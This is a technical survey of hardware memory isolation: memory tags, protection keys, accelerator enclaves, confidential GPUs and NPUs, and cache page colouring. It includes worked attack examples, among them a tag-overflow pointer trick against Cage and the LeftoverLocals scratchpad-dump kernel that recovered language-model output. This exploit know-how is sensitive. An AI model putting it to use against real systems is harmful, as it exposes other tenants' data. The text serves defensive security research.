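*Cage* (Fink, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies tags to WebAssembly, a portable code format that browsers and cloud servers use to run untrusted programs. A WebAssembly program, the guest, accesses memory through indices into its own block, and the host adds each index to the block's starting address. Cage puts the guest's tag in that starting address and clears the tag bits of every index.

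Suppose the host's memory has tag 0 and the guest's has tag 5. The guest wants to read a secret key that the host keeps at address `0x7f3000000000`:

```
base = 0x05007f2000000000       # start of the guest's block, tag 5
i    = 0x0b00001000000000       # index chosen by the guest

# if the host adds i unchanged:
base + i = 0x10007f3000000000   # tag 0, address of the key

# if the host first clears bits 56 to 59 of i:
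i        = 0x0000001000000000
base + i = 0x05007f3000000000   # tag 5, same address
```

The guest chose the digit `b` because b + 5 is 10 in hexadecimal, which leaves a 0 in the tag's position and a 1 in the digit before it, which the processor ignores. The pointer's tag would then match the host's memory, and the guest would get the key. The clearing step prevents this by keeping the pointer's tag at 5, so the access fails.

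Even if the guest knows every tag in the process, it can't make a pointer with a tag other than 5. The protection is therefore certain, unlike the 15/16 chance that random tags offer, but it depends on the added instructions. If the compiler failed to clear the tag bits for just one load, the guest could use that load to read the host's memory.

Tags can still make up for other compiler mistakes. Fink and colleagues mention CVE-2023-26489, a bug in a WebAssembly compiler that let malicious guests access memory outside their blocks. With Cage, such an access would still carry the guest's tag, so it would fail on memory with a different tag.

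This works only if the host's memory has tag checks too, because otherwise a guest could read any untagged host page. Noh and colleagues point out that the whole process must therefore use MTE, which can slow down both the host program and the guest.

Cage reserves one of its 16 tags, tag 0, for the host, so one process can hold at most 15 guests. If Cage also uses tags to catch bugs inside a guest, only one of the four tag bits separates guest from host. The process can then hold only one guest, and the chance of missing an error inside it rises to 1/7. Cage does not protect against side channels.

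Forcing also lets a host lock data quickly. In the Firefox experiment, the untrusted component could use only pointers with tag 0, so the browser could lock data by giving it any other tag. Noh and colleagues warn that a multithreaded program would need extra synchronisation instructions, which would cancel the speed advantage over copying.

### Are tags faster than software checks?

A 32-bit WebAssembly index can't reach beyond 4 GiB, so the host can reserve that range and leave the unused part unmapped. The page table then stops any access outside the guest's memory. A 64-bit index could reach much further, so the compiler normally adds a bounds check before each access. Fink and colleagues found that moving from 32-bit to 64-bit indices slowed programs by about 6% to 8% on the Pixel 8's two faster types of core and by 52% on its Little core.

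Cage replaces these bounds checks with tag checks. Fink and colleagues report that this made PolyBench/C, a set of small numerical programs, 3.7% faster on the Performance core, 5.1% on the Big core and 33.9% on the Little core.

Noh and colleagues examined Cage's published code and found that it left most of the guest's memory unchecked. Cage turned on tag checks for memory the guest had at startup, but not for memory the guest requested later. Some of the startup memory came from files, and Linux doesn't support tags for such pages. In one program, only 16 of 784 pages had tag checks. Cage's reported speedups are therefore weak evidence of how fast a working version would run. The prototype's isolation was probably weaker than intended too, because a wrong tag has no effect on an unchecked page.

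For their tests, Noh and colleagues adapted ColorGuard from *Segue & ColorGuard* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025). The original uses Intel's Memory Protection Keys (MPK). The operating system gives each page one of 16 keys, and a register holds the current thread's access rights for each key. Pointers carry no key. This scheme, which some writers call "page colouring", does not affect which part of a cache a page uses.

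ColorGuard saves address space. WebAssembly hosts normally leave 4 GiB unmapped after each guest's block so that the compiler can omit many bounds checks. Suppose that a guest needs only 1 GiB but its accesses can reach 8 GiB from the start of its block. Without keys, each guest takes up 8 GiB of addresses. ColorGuard can place the guests 1 GiB apart and give eight neighbours different keys:

```
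start of block    0     1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8 GiB
key               1     2     3     4     5     6     7     8     1
```

If the first guest reads past its own block, it reaches a page whose key its thread may not use. The ninth guest can reuse key 1 because the compiler's address calculations keep it out of the first guest's reach. The number of keys therefore doesn't limit the number of guests, and in this example eight times as many fit into the same address space.

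Noh and colleagues replaced the keys with MTE tags, since no Arm chip on sale had page keys. Only the guests' memory needed tag checks in this version. Many PolyBench/C programs ran at a competitive speed, but the worst slowdown factors were high:

| Core | Worst slowdown |
|---|---|
| Pixel Little | 1.31 |
| Pixel Big | 1.26 |
| Pixel Performance | 3.65 |
| AmpereOne | 5.6 |

The causes were the hardware problems described earlier, such as AmpereOne's trouble with store-to-load forwarding. WebAssembly makes them worse because it moves arrays from the stack into the guest's memory, where every access needs a tag check. Noh and colleagues say that software fault isolation usually slows code on Arm by less than 10% and that page keys add no overhead to individual accesses.

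These measurements don't show how fast a corrected Cage would be, because Noh and colleagues used a different compiler and ColorGuard does not replace the same bounds checks. Tags could still be faster for 64-bit guests on a simple core, where Fink and colleagues found software checks very slow. But AmpereOne, the server chip in these tests, had the worst result, so an operator has little reason to choose tags over software isolation for speed. That could change with Ampere's next generation of cores.

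Tags slow a program less when they protect a small, rarely used area. Noh and colleagues used a tag to protect a program's shadow stack, which is a second copy of its functions' return addresses. This added 2.3% to 2.8% to the running time on the Pixel's cores, about the same as existing methods that sign the addresses.

### Compartments inside a kernel

Linux loads many device drivers and other components as modules, which share an address space with the rest of the kernel. McKee, Giannaris and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Kernel Hacks with HAKC*, examined 567 serious Linux vulnerabilities. They attributed 301 to drivers and sound code, a group that includes NVIDIA's GPU driver. They judged that memory safety alone would not stop 229 of the 567, but that dividing the kernel into compartments would.

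HAKC assumes that modules have bugs but are not malicious. An attacker may be able to corrupt a module's pointers but can't load their own module. HAKC is therefore meant to contain an exploited module, and it doesn't protect against a hostile driver.

Sixteen tags are too few for a kernel with many modules, so HAKC combines them with pointer authentication, an Arm feature that stores a cryptographic signature in a pointer's unused upper bits. The signature depends on the address, a secret key and a 64-bit value called the context. HAKC uses 48 bits of the context for a compartment number and 16 bits for the colours, one bit per MTE tag. This allows 2^48 × 16 combinations of compartment and colour, or about 4.5 × 10^15.

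Each compartment contains up to 16 groups of code and data, called cliques, each with its own colour. Before code uses a pointer, instructions added by the compiler read the colour of the target memory and compare it with a list of colours that the code may access. With four colours instead of 16, the calculation looks like this:

```
colours this code may access:   0011   # red and blue

target is blue:    0010 AND 0011 = 0010   # matches the signed colour
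target is green:   0100 AND 0011 = 0000   # does not match 0100
```

The processor then checks the signature using the result and the compartment number. If the target is green, the context is wrong and the check fails. It also fails if the target is blue but belongs to another compartment, or if an attacker has changed the address and can't sign it again. HAKC uses MTE only to store colours and doesn't rely on MTE's comparison of pointer and memory tags.

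When one compartment passes data to another, HAKC gives the data a new colour and signs its pointers again, then reverses both changes when the call returns. It doesn't find other copies of those pointers, and an old copy may still work if the two cliques have the same colour. McKee and colleagues leave developers to remove such copies. HAKC also can't prevent code outside the compartments from corrupting ordinary data inside them.

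McKee and colleagues applied HAKC to Linux's IPv6 networking module, which has more than 55,000 lines of code. They used one compartment with two cliques that could access each other's data, so this did not test fine-grained separation. Web-server performance fell by 1.6% to 24% on average. When they also put a packet-filtering module in a compartment, the server handled 62% to 72% as many requests per second as with an unmodified kernel.

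These figures are estimates because no chip with MTE was available. The researchers used a Raspberry Pi 4 and replaced the missing instructions with ordinary ones they expected to take as long. *Sfitag* (Seo, You and colleagues, 2023), which combined software fault isolation with memory tags for Arm kernel extensions, also relied on substitute instructions.

Noh and colleagues later tested both sets of substitutes against real MTE hardware. HAKC's substitutes predicted almost no slowdown for any SPEC program, but some programs slowed down considerably on real MTE. SFITag's substitutes predicted that the sequence-search program would take over 3.5 times as long on the Pixel's Big core in asynchronous mode, but the real slowdown was negligible. These tests used ordinary heap tagging, so they don't show how large the error in the kernel results is, or in which direction. Anyone considering either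 system would have to measure it again on a chip with MTE.

### Hardware control over tags and keys

Weiser, Werner and colleagues (2019), in *TIMBER-V*, put the restrictions into the processor itself. TIMBER-V is a design for small devices with RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set. It protects enclaves even if an attacker controls the operating system. Each 4-byte word of memory has a 2-bit tag with one of four meanings:

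| Tag | Memory it marks | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Ordinary programs and the operating system | Any code |
| TU | Enclaves | Enclaves and TagRoot |
| TS | TagRoot, a small trusted manager | TagRoot |
| TC | Entry points to trusted code | TagRoot |

Pointers have no tags in this design, so an attacker has no pointer tag to forge. The processor works out the running code's rights from the tag on the instructions it is executing. It blocks an ordinary program from reading a word tagged TU, however the program computed the address. These tags are therefore closer to owner labels than to MTE's tags.

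An enclave can turn ordinary memory into enclave memory by changing its tag from N to TU, and can later change it back. This lets enclaves and ordinary code share one heap and one stack without leaving large areas unused. Ordinary code can enter an enclave only at an instruction tagged TC, so an attacker cannot jump into the middle of a function and skip a security check.

A two-bit tag can't distinguish many enclaves, so TIMBER-V also uses a memory protection unit, which limits each process to certain address ranges. In simulation, a simple version slowed programs by 25.2%, and a version with a cache for tags slowed them by 2.6%. Weiser and colleagues don't address physical attacks or prevent side channels in software. They suggest that the same tag checks could stop devices from reading or writing trusted memory directly.

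On larger Arm systems, an enclave can be a whole virtual machine, and a bug in any of its components can expose the rest. *HiveTEE* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) combines MTE with Arm's hardware for such enclaves to divide the application inside into separate domains.

Protection keys need similar restrictions before they can confine hostile code. Under MPK, any code can run WRPKRU, the instruction that changes the thread's access rights. ColorGuard relies on the WebAssembly compiler to leave this instruction out of the code it generates. Sartakov explains that the first version of Arm's equivalent, the Permission Overlay Extension (POE), has the same weakness.

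The second version, POE2, keeps access rights in tables that the operating system manages. The processor looks up a right using the key of the running code's page, the key of the target page, and a number called the thread index. A program can change its thread index with the TCHANGE instruction, but only to values that the tables allow.

Moving between two components takes two steps, because TCHANGE changes only the thread index and a jump changes only the key of the running code. Between the steps, the thread is in a state with its own rights. The tables don't control where in the other component's code the jump lands, so hostile code could jump past a check, much as it could in TIMBER-V without the TC tag.

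Sartakov's system, Complets, puts a short piece of trusted code called a trampoline between the components. If an untrusted component wants to write to a file, the call proceeds as follows:

1. The component jumps to the trampoline, which has its own key. At this point the thread can only use TCHANGE to enter the trampoline's own state or jump back.
2. After TCHANGE, the trampoline identifies the caller from its previous thread index and saves the caller's registers in memory that the caller can't write to.
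3. The trampoline changes the thread index again and jumps to the correct function in the trusted part of the program.

The trampoline has fewer than 100 instructions, which makes it easier to check and leaves an attacker little code to misuse. Complets assumes that untrusted code may run any instruction, so unlike Cage and ColorGuard it doesn't need a compiler to restrict that code. It does need a trustworthy kernel and trampoline.

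A one-way switch takes about 75 instructions. Sartakov ran Complets only on Arm's software model of a processor with POE2, which shows whether a program works but not how fast it would run on a chip. The instruction count is a poor guide to the switch's speed because the processor also has to look up several tables, and how long that takes will depend on how well it caches them.

The table compares the designs. "Colour" stands for a tag or a key.

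| Design | Number of colours | Smallest unit | Switch between components | Who can change the colour of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage | 16, for up to 15 guests | 16 bytes | Use another starting address | Any code that can run STG, so the compiler must leave it out |
| HAKC | 16 per compartment | 16 bytes | Recolour the data passed and sign its pointers again | The kernel and instructions added by the compiler |
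| TIMBER-V | 4 | 4 bytes | Jump to an entry point, with no added delay | TagRoot, and enclaves within limits |
| ColorGuard with MPK | 16, reusable beyond a guest's reach | One page | Write to one register | The operating system, but any code that can run WRPKRU can change its own rights |
| Complets with POE2 | A separate key and thread index for each component | One page | About 75 instructions | The operating system |

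## How do owner labels protect enclaves inside an accelerator?

LeftoverLocals, an attack that let one user read another's conversation with a language model, worked because the affected GPUs neither cleared the scratchpad between kernels nor recorded whose data was in it. An owner label on each scratchpad line would let the hardware refuse such a read. Researchers have built prototypes with these labels, but products on sale mostly protect enclaves in larger units, such as a page, a partition or the whole device.

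### How LeftoverLocals recovered a conversation

The attacker only needs permission to run programs on the GPU. A kernel of fewer than ten lines copies the scratchpad into main memory without having written anything there first:

```
for each position i in the scratchpad:
    dump[i] = scratchpad[i]     # holds whatever the last kernel left
```

Trail of Bits ran this kernel on an AMD GPU beside llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The attack recovered roughly 181 MB per query from a model with about 33 layers, including about 80 MB of the model's weights. That is enough for an attacker to recognise a publicly available model and then download its complete weights.

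Next, the attacker waits for the model's last layer, which multiplies a weight matrix of about 128 MB by a vector of about 4 KB. The vector fits in the scratchpad, so the attacker can steal all of it, repeat the multiplication with the downloaded weights, and obtain the next piece of the answer. The recovered text had some repeated, missing or wrong words but was easy to follow.

The researchers made the attack easier to demonstrate by replacing llama.cpp's code for this multiplication with a more conventional version that keeps the whole vector in the scratchpad. They say an attack on the original code is possible but needs more complicated algebra. The method also depends on the model being public, because the attacker cannot use it to steal all the weights of a secret model.

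Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers. In addition to the leaks on Apple, AMD and Qualcomm devices, Google found one on some GPUs from Imagination. When Trail of Bits published the attack in January 2024, the fixes were incomplete:

| Manufacturer | Status in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed in the A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked |
| AMD | Devices still affected while the company looked into solutions |
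| Qualcomm | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |

Developers can protect themselves by having each kernel overwrite the scratchpad before it ends. But a compiler may remove those writes because nothing reads the result, and many kernels are in libraries that developers can't easily inspect.

### sNPU's labels on cores and scratchpad lines

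Feng and colleagues designed sNPU for NPUs that share a chip and main memory with the CPU, as in phones. Like Arm's TrustZone, which is widely used in phones, sNPU divides the hardware into a secure world and a normal world. Its security depends on the hardware and a small program called the NPU Monitor, but not on the NPU's driver, compiler or scheduler.

Every NPU core has a bit that is 1 if the core is running a secure task and 0 otherwise. Only a special instruction, available to the secure side of the CPU, can change it. Each scratchpad line also has a one-bit label. A line holds at least 128 bits of data, so the label adds less than 1% to the storage needed.

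The rules depend on whether one core or several can use the scratchpad:

| Access | Private scratchpad | Shared scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Allowed only if the core's bit matches the line's | An ordinary core can't read a secure line |
| Write | Always allowed, and the line takes the core's bit | An ordinary core can't write to a secure line |
| Effect of a secure core's access | Only a write changes the line's bit | Any access marks the line as secure |

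Suppose a phone uses core 1 first for face recognition, which is a secure task, and then for a game. The private scratchpad's rules produce this sequence:

```
core bit   action                                  result
1          face recognition writes to line 40      line bit becomes 1
1          face recognition reads line 40          allowed
0          game reads line 40                      refused
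0          game writes its own data to line 40     line bit becomes 0
0          game reads line 40                      allowed, old data is gone
```

The third step is the LeftoverLocals attack, and it fails. The fourth step doesn't compromise secrecy, because the write destroys the old data without revealing it. If the face-recognition task later returns and tries to read line 40, the bits no longer match, so it can't read the game's data as its own.

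When cores share a scratchpad, the face-recognition task may still be running on core 1 while the game runs on core 2. The game could corrupt data the secure task is using, so the hardware also blocks the game's writes to secure lines. A special instruction makes a secure line ordinary again. The trusted software must clear the line first, or the game could read what is left in it.

NPU cores also send results directly to each other over a network on the chip. A compromised scheduler could put a malicious task on a core that is due to receive another task's results. In sNPU, the first part of each packet carries the sender's bit, and an ordinary core cannot accept a packet from a secure one. The hardware makes this check once per transfer, then reserves the connection until the transfer ends.

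This bit doesn't show whether the driver has arranged the cores correctly. If a task needs a square of four cores and the driver assigns a row of four, the task's data may pass to the wrong cores. So the NPU Monitor checks both the arrangement and the task's code before it loads a secure task.

For main memory, sNPU replaces the IOMMU with a few registers inside the NPU. NPUs fetch data in tiles, which are contiguous pieces of a matrix. One set of registers translates a tile's virtual addresses into physical ones. Another set specifies a range of physical memory and the types of access allowed there. If the game requests a transfer from the memory that holds the face data, the check against this second set blocks it.

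One check covers a whole transfer, whereas an IOMMU checks each packet. An IOMMU would need 1,024 checks for a 64 KB tile split into 64-byte packets. In tests, sNPU needed about 5% as many translations as an IOMMU.

### What the prototype showed

Feng and colleagues built sNPU on an FPGA and ran six neural networks on it, five for images and one for text. An IOMMU that stored four translations reduced performance by up to nearly 20%, and one that stored 32 reduced it by nearly 10%. With sNPU's registers, the loss was about zero. The packet check caused no delay. The whole design needed about 1% more on-chip memory and almost no other extra hardware.

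These figures exclude the time to copy and decrypt a secure model, which the researchers say can happen in advance. The text model was BERT, which is tiny by current standards, so the results need confirmation on larger language models.

A single bit also can't separate two tasks of the same kind. Two ordinary apps both have label 0, so one could still use LeftoverLocals against the other. Two secure tasks both have label 1 and depend on the NPU Monitor to keep them apart. Feng and colleagues note that longer labels would allow more security domains but take up more of the scratchpad. A cloud NPU with 100 tenants would need 7 bits per line, or about 5.5% of a 128-bit line.

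sNPU doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels. The game can't read the face data, but it can still time its own use of shared hardware, a problem that page colouring addresses for caches and memory channels.

*TeeM3* (Asmussen, Haas and colleagues, 2026) avoids the limit of two owners by labelling regions instead of lines. Its chip consists of tiles, each containing a processor core, an accelerator or memory. Every tile has a control unit with registers that hold an address range and the number of the tile that owns that range. When a request arrives, the unit compares the sender's number with the owner's. An enclave can reserve part of an accelerator's scratchpad this way, so that even the operating system's kernel can't read it.

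An enclave can also lock its connections to other tiles so that the kernel can't redirect them. The kernel can still reset a tile, because otherwise a faulty enclave could occupy it forever. It could therefore kill one of two cooperating enclaves and load its own program on the same tile to receive the other's messages. To prevent this, TeeM3 counts each tile's resets, and a connection stops working when the count changes.

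The prototype has 16 range registers per tile, and each range's size must be a power of two, so it suits a few large regions better than many small ones. Setting up a connection took less than 4% longer for an enclave than for an ordinary program. Each enclave has its own core, which removes side channels within a core, but the tiles still share main memory and the network between them. The prototype's accelerators do encryption and hashing, so nobody has yet shown how well the scheme works for neural networks.

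### Four ways to share a scratchpad

The simplest defence against LeftoverLocals is to flush the scratchpad before another task uses it. On an NPU, the system must also save an interrupted task's data and restore it later. Feng and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 25% when they flushed after every tile. Flushing after every five layers caused little slowdown, but an urgent task could then have to wait a long time. Flushing also doesn't help when two tasks use the scratchpad at once.

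A fixed partition gives secure and non-secure tasks separate parts of the scratchpad. Feng and colleagues tried giving secure tasks a quarter, half or three-quarters of the space. BERT and the image-recognition network AlexNet slowed considerably when their part was small, while two other networks hardly changed. No single division worked well for every pair of tasks.

TrustZone-style protection, which the smartphone NPU with a single security bit uses, switches the whole NPU between the normal and secure worlds. The system must clear sensitive data at every switch. It must also move the entire driver into the secure world, where a bug in the driver could endanger other secrets. The driver for NVDLA, an NVIDIA accelerator design, has about 631,000 lines of code, compared with about 13,000 for the NPU Monitor.

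| Method | Secure and ordinary tasks at the same time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing | No | Slow if frequent, long waits if rare |
| Fixed partition | Yes | One side may run short while the other has unused space |
| Whole-device switching | No | Large trusted driver and idle hardware |
| Labels on each line | Yes | Extra bits, and few owners unless the labels are longer |

The comparison between partitions and labels is somewhat biased towards labels, because Feng and colleagues let the labelled scratchpad use the division that minimised the total time for each pair of tasks but kept the partitions fixed. A partition that the system could resize while tasks run would probably come closer to the labelled scratchpad's performance. Labels would still make resizing easier, because any free line can change owner without the system having to move the data in nearby lines.

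### Labels that follow secret data

sNPU keeps other tasks away from a secure task's data, but the secure task itself can still leak that data through a bug or on purpose. This matters to someone who sends private data to a service whose code they can't inspect. ElAtali, Jekel and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Oblivious ML Accelerators using Hardware Security Extensions*, describe Dolma, which protects the data even if all the software on the server is malicious. It is a modified version of Gemmini, the open-source matrix accelerator that sNPU's prototype also used.

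Dolma labels data, and the labels pass to everything calculated from it. The user sends the data encrypted. A CPU instruction decrypts it and attaches the user's label in one step, so software never has access to an unlabelled decrypted copy. Programs can calculate with labelled data, but the CPU stops them from sending it out or using it to choose a memory address or the next instruction. Another instruction encrypts the result for the user and removes the label.

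Gemmini's basic operation is:

C = A × B + D

In a neural network, each row of A can hold a different user's input, while B holds the model's weights. Row *i* of the result depends on row *i* of A, row *i* of D and all of B. Dolma gives each row one label, with 0 for data that isn't secret, and applies this rule:

```
labels = all non-zero labels on A[i], D[i] and the rows of B
if there are none:           C[i] gets label 0
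if they are all the same:    C[i] gets that label
if two of them differ:       stop with an error
```

If Alice's label is 3, Bob's is 7 and the weights belong to a company with label 5, the rule has these effects:

| A[i] | B | D[i] | C[i] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Alice) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 (Bob) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 (Alice) | 0 | 7 (Bob) | Refused |
| 3 (Alice) | 5 (company) | 0 | Refused |

Inputs from two users, Alice and Bob, can pass through the accelerator one right after the other because their rows never mix. An operation that combines Alice's data with Bob's must fail because the result would contain information about both users, and sending it to either would reveal something about the other.

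In the last case, a company can't label its weights as secret and also let Alice use them, so it has to leave the model unlabelled, and the server's software can read it. That is acceptable if the server's operator owns the model, but not if the company is renting the server and wants to hide the weights from the operator.

Scratchpad rows have labels too. If a malicious operating system interrupts Alice's program and gives another process the scratchpad, that process can calculate with her data but can't remove her label. The hardware releases the result only when it is encrypted with her label's key.

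Gemmini multiplies matrices in a grid of small units, and adding label circuits to each unit would take a lot of extra hardware. Since a row always takes the same number of steps to pass through the grid, Dolma works out the result's label beforehand and sends it through a separate queue with the same delay. The extra hardware therefore grows more slowly than the grid.

ElAtali and colleagues compared Dolma with unmodified Gemmini on an FPGA by classifying 100 images with the neural network ResNet-50. Dolma was 5.6% slower on average over three grid sizes. With the largest grid, it was 4.4% slower, used 16.7% more of the FPGA's resources and drew an estimated 16.5% more power. Most of the slowdown appears to come from labels in main memory, where each 64 bits of data has an 8-bit label. The labels take up 11% of the total space for data and labels, compared with 3% for MTE.

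Unlike sNPU, Dolma covers timing side channels, because Gemmini takes the same time whatever values it multiplies. Many other accelerators skip multiplications by zero to save time, so their speed can reveal how many zeros the data contains. These accelerators would have to turn off skipping for labelled data. GPUs would need further changes because their kernels can choose different instructions depending on the data.

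ElAtali and colleagues also produced a machine-checked proof about a mathematical model of the accelerator. In this model, if two runs differ only in their secret values, everything an attacker can observe is the same in both. A mistake in the actual circuit could still cause a leak, and the proof does not cover attacks that require physical access to the chip.

### Page ownership in confidential virtual machines

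Cloud providers already use owner labels on the host to protect confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves that each contain a complete operating system. Each label covers a whole page. The cloud operator's hypervisor, which manages the virtual machines, still controls some of the page tables, so the hardware keeps a second table that records each page's owner. The hypervisor can't change this table at will.

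In Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), this table assigns each 4 KB block of physical memory to one of four worlds: normal, secure, realm or root. Confidential virtual machines belong to the realm world, and the hypervisor belongs to the normal world. If the hypervisor maps one of Alice's pages into its own address space, the translation succeeds but the ownership check fails.

Arm's table doesn't record which virtual machine owns a page. A trusted program, the Realm Management Monitor, uses ordinary page tables to separate Alice's machine from Bob's. Wang and colleagues put the monitor's size at about 33,000 lines of code. This resembles sNPU, where the hardware enforces a coarse label and trusted software makes the finer distinctions.

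AMD's version, SEV-SNP, has a more detailed table. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the address that machine uses for it. If the hypervisor swaps two of Alice's pages, both still have the right owner, but their addresses no longer match, so the hardware blocks the access. The table also stops the hypervisor from writing to her pages. The hypervisor can still read them, but it normally gets only encrypted data, because the processor encrypts each confidential machine's memory with a different key.

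These tables cover the host's memory, so an accelerator that shares this memory can benefit from them directly. Wang and colleagues list two research designs, CAGE and Portal, that use Arm's table to protect GPU tasks on chips with shared memory. But the table can't fully replace the accelerator's own checks. For example, it can't allow reads while forbidding writes. Wang and colleagues also warn that relying on it too heavily can disrupt how an accelerator works.

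The host's tables don't cover a large GPU's own memory, and they keep the GPU out of a confidential machine's private pages. To send data to the GPU, the machine encrypts it and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it.

A newer standard called TDISP removes this detour. A security module on the accelerator proves its identity to the confidential machine, and the two set up an encrypted connection. The machine can then give the accelerator direct access to its private pages. Arm, AMD and Intel have each published an extension of their confidential machines that follows this approach. According to Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA's B200 supports TDISP too.

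The confidential machine must still trust the accelerator and usually its driver. NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver has 1.4 million lines of code. Wang and colleagues found that only about 9,600 of them deal specifically with confidential computing, but a bug elsewhere in the driver could also expose the machine's data.

### Encrypted and fenced memory on NVIDIA GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode on the H100 combines a confidential virtual machine on the host with protection inside the GPU. Before sending any data, the user can ask the GPU for attestation, a cryptographic proof that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. The data then passes through several places with different protection:

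| Location | Protection |
|---|---|
| Confidential machine's private memory | Encrypted by the CPU, with access checks |
| Bounce buffer on the host | The operator can read it, but the contents are encrypted |
| Connection between CPU and GPU | Encrypted |
| GPU's main memory | Not encrypted; hardware firewalls keep the host out |
| GPU's caches and scratchpads | Not encrypted; inside the same fence |

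Wang and colleagues see little physical risk in leaving the H100's main memory unencrypted. The GPU's memory chips are stacked in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have difficulty probing the wires between them. The risk is greater on GPUs whose memory chips sit separately on the circuit board.

An attacker who gets past the access controls through a flaw in the firewall, the firmware or the GPU's page tables could read data that encryption might have protected. When several tenants share the GPU in this mode, MIG partitions separate them.

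Encrypting the accelerator's memory as well could slow the accelerator down considerably. CPUs typically encrypt memory in 64-byte blocks and store an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication code for each block, which adds 25% to the space the data needs. The counter stops an attacker from replacing new data with an older copy. An accelerator that fetches a 1 MB tile would have to process a counter and a code for each of the tile's 16,384 blocks.

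Wang and colleagues simulated an NPU with encrypted memory running nine language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. Exchanging security information with the CPU added 48% to 73% to the time before the first word and 40% to 45% to the time for the rest of the answer. These figures apply to a design in which the CPU and the accelerator protect blocks of different sizes and must convert between them. Some research designs remove much of this extra work by using one counter for a whole tile. The results are therefore a reason not to reuse the CPU's method unchanged, but they don't show that encrypting accelerator memory always adds this much delay.

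Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 leave data open to some form of physical attack because they lack encryption where it is needed. Of the 44 accelerators on which researchers built or simulated these designs, 34 don't support attestation, and only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA have deployed a complete version. Without attestation, a dishonest operator could send a user's data to an imitation of the accelerator that records everything.

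### Giving one tenant the whole NPU

NVIDIA's mode relies on the CPU to protect the confidential machine. Researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich wanted to remove that dependence. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, proposed a design for Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre NPU with 32 GB of memory, in which the NPU is the only trusted part of the server. A later version is called GuardAIn. In *GUARDAIN*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues explain how it handles a request:

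1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the NPU.
2. The host copies the encrypted model and input into the NPU's memory.
3. When the host asks the NPU to start, the NPU's firmware removes the host's access to that memory.
4. The NPU checks that the model's operations and their order are the ones its owner specified, and decrypts the model and the input.
5. After the calculation, the NPU encrypts the result with the user's key and lets the host read it.

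The third step must come before the fourth because the host could otherwise read the model as soon as the NPU decrypted it. The firmware also prevents the host from placing the result at an address that overlaps the model. Without this check, the host might obtain part of the model when it regains access to the result.

As on the H100, the data in the NPU's main memory is unencrypted during calculation, and a fence keeps the host out. This makes the design fast. With an input of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it slowed a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters by 0.028% and a much smaller model by 0.91%. The NPU decrypts the weights only once, before the first request. The researchers changed the NPU's firmware but not its hardware.

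GuardAIn can also combine one party's secret model with another's secret data, which Dolma does not allow, but both parties must trust the NPU's firmware. The host can still see the model's structure, though not its weights, and GuardAIn doesn't protect against side channels.

The design needs no owner labels inside the NPU because only one tenant uses it at a time. Dhar and colleagues argued in 2024 that sharing was irrelevant for large language models, which filled more than 90% of the Ascend's memory in their tests. In the later paper, they still prefer a single tenant, partly because sharing slows answers, but they call the lack of sharing a limitation.

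Their argument is based on memory use, so it is compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding that most workloads used less than half of a TPU's computing capacity. A model can fill the memory while many of the computing units are idle. The case for sharing also depends on how much memory the device has. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 16-bit weights takes up 17.4 GB, more than half of the Ascend's memory but less than 10% of a B200's. An operator who runs models of this size on a B200 has a strong reason to put several tenants on it, and then needs partitions or labels to keep them apart.

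## How does page colouring separate tenants in caches and memory channels?

Page colouring reduces the cache contention that page tables and owner labels leave in place.

### How an address gets its colour

A cache consists of sets, and each set holds a fixed number of lines, known as ways. The hardware uses certain bits of a physical address to choose the set for its data. A 2 MB cache with 16 ways and 64-byte lines has 2,048 sets, so it needs 11 bits for this choice:

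```
bits 0 to 5      position within the 64-byte line
bits 6 to 16     cache set

bits 0 to 11     position within a 4 KB page
bits 12 and up   physical page number
```

Bits 12 to 16 are part of both the set number and the page number. The operating system controls them because it decides which physical page a program gets. These five bits are the page's colour, and they have 2^5 = 32 possible values.

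Separate page tables don't keep tenants out of each other's cache sets. Suppose Alice's table maps a page to physical page 64 and Bob's maps one to physical page 96. Both numbers are multiples of 32, so both physical pages have colour 0 and compete for the same 64 sets. If the operating system gave Bob page 97 instead, his data would go to different sets.

The number of colours follows from the size of the cache:

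colours = cache size / (ways × page size)

For the 2 MB, 16-way cache, this gives:

| Page size | Calculation | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 2 MB / 64 KB | 32 |
| 64 KB | 2 MB / 1 MB | 2 |
| 2 MB | 2 MB / 32 MB | None, because every page covers all the sets |

Small caches also have too few colours to divide between tenants. A 32 KB level-1 cache with eight ways and 4 KB pages has only one colour, and *Volcano* (2021), a paper on cache attacks, lists such caches as impossible to isolate by colour. The system has to flush them when it switches between tenants.

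The formula can overestimate the number of colours in a large cache. Intel's processors divide their last-level cache into slices, and *Cracking Intel Sandy Bridge's Cache Hash Function* (2015) describes how a hash of many address bits chooses the slice. Kostas, Gizopoulos and Karakostas (2026) used an Intel processor with a 16 MB, 16-way cache in *Colored Huge Pages*. The formula gives 256 colours for this cache, but their system supports only 16, probably in part because of the slices.

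An operating system that colours pages for security must close some loopholes. *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* (2015) explains that an attacker with a huge page could evade the separation, since the page spans several colours. The researchers therefore disabled automatic huge pages and restricted access to other huge pages. They also turned off a Linux feature that merges identical pages from different programs to save memory.

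### Colours inside a huge page

Giving up huge pages can slow programs down considerably. A processor keeps recent address translations in a small cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). One TLB entry for a 2 MB page covers as much memory as 512 entries for 4 KB pages, so programs with a lot of data need fewer slow page-table lookups when they use huge pages.

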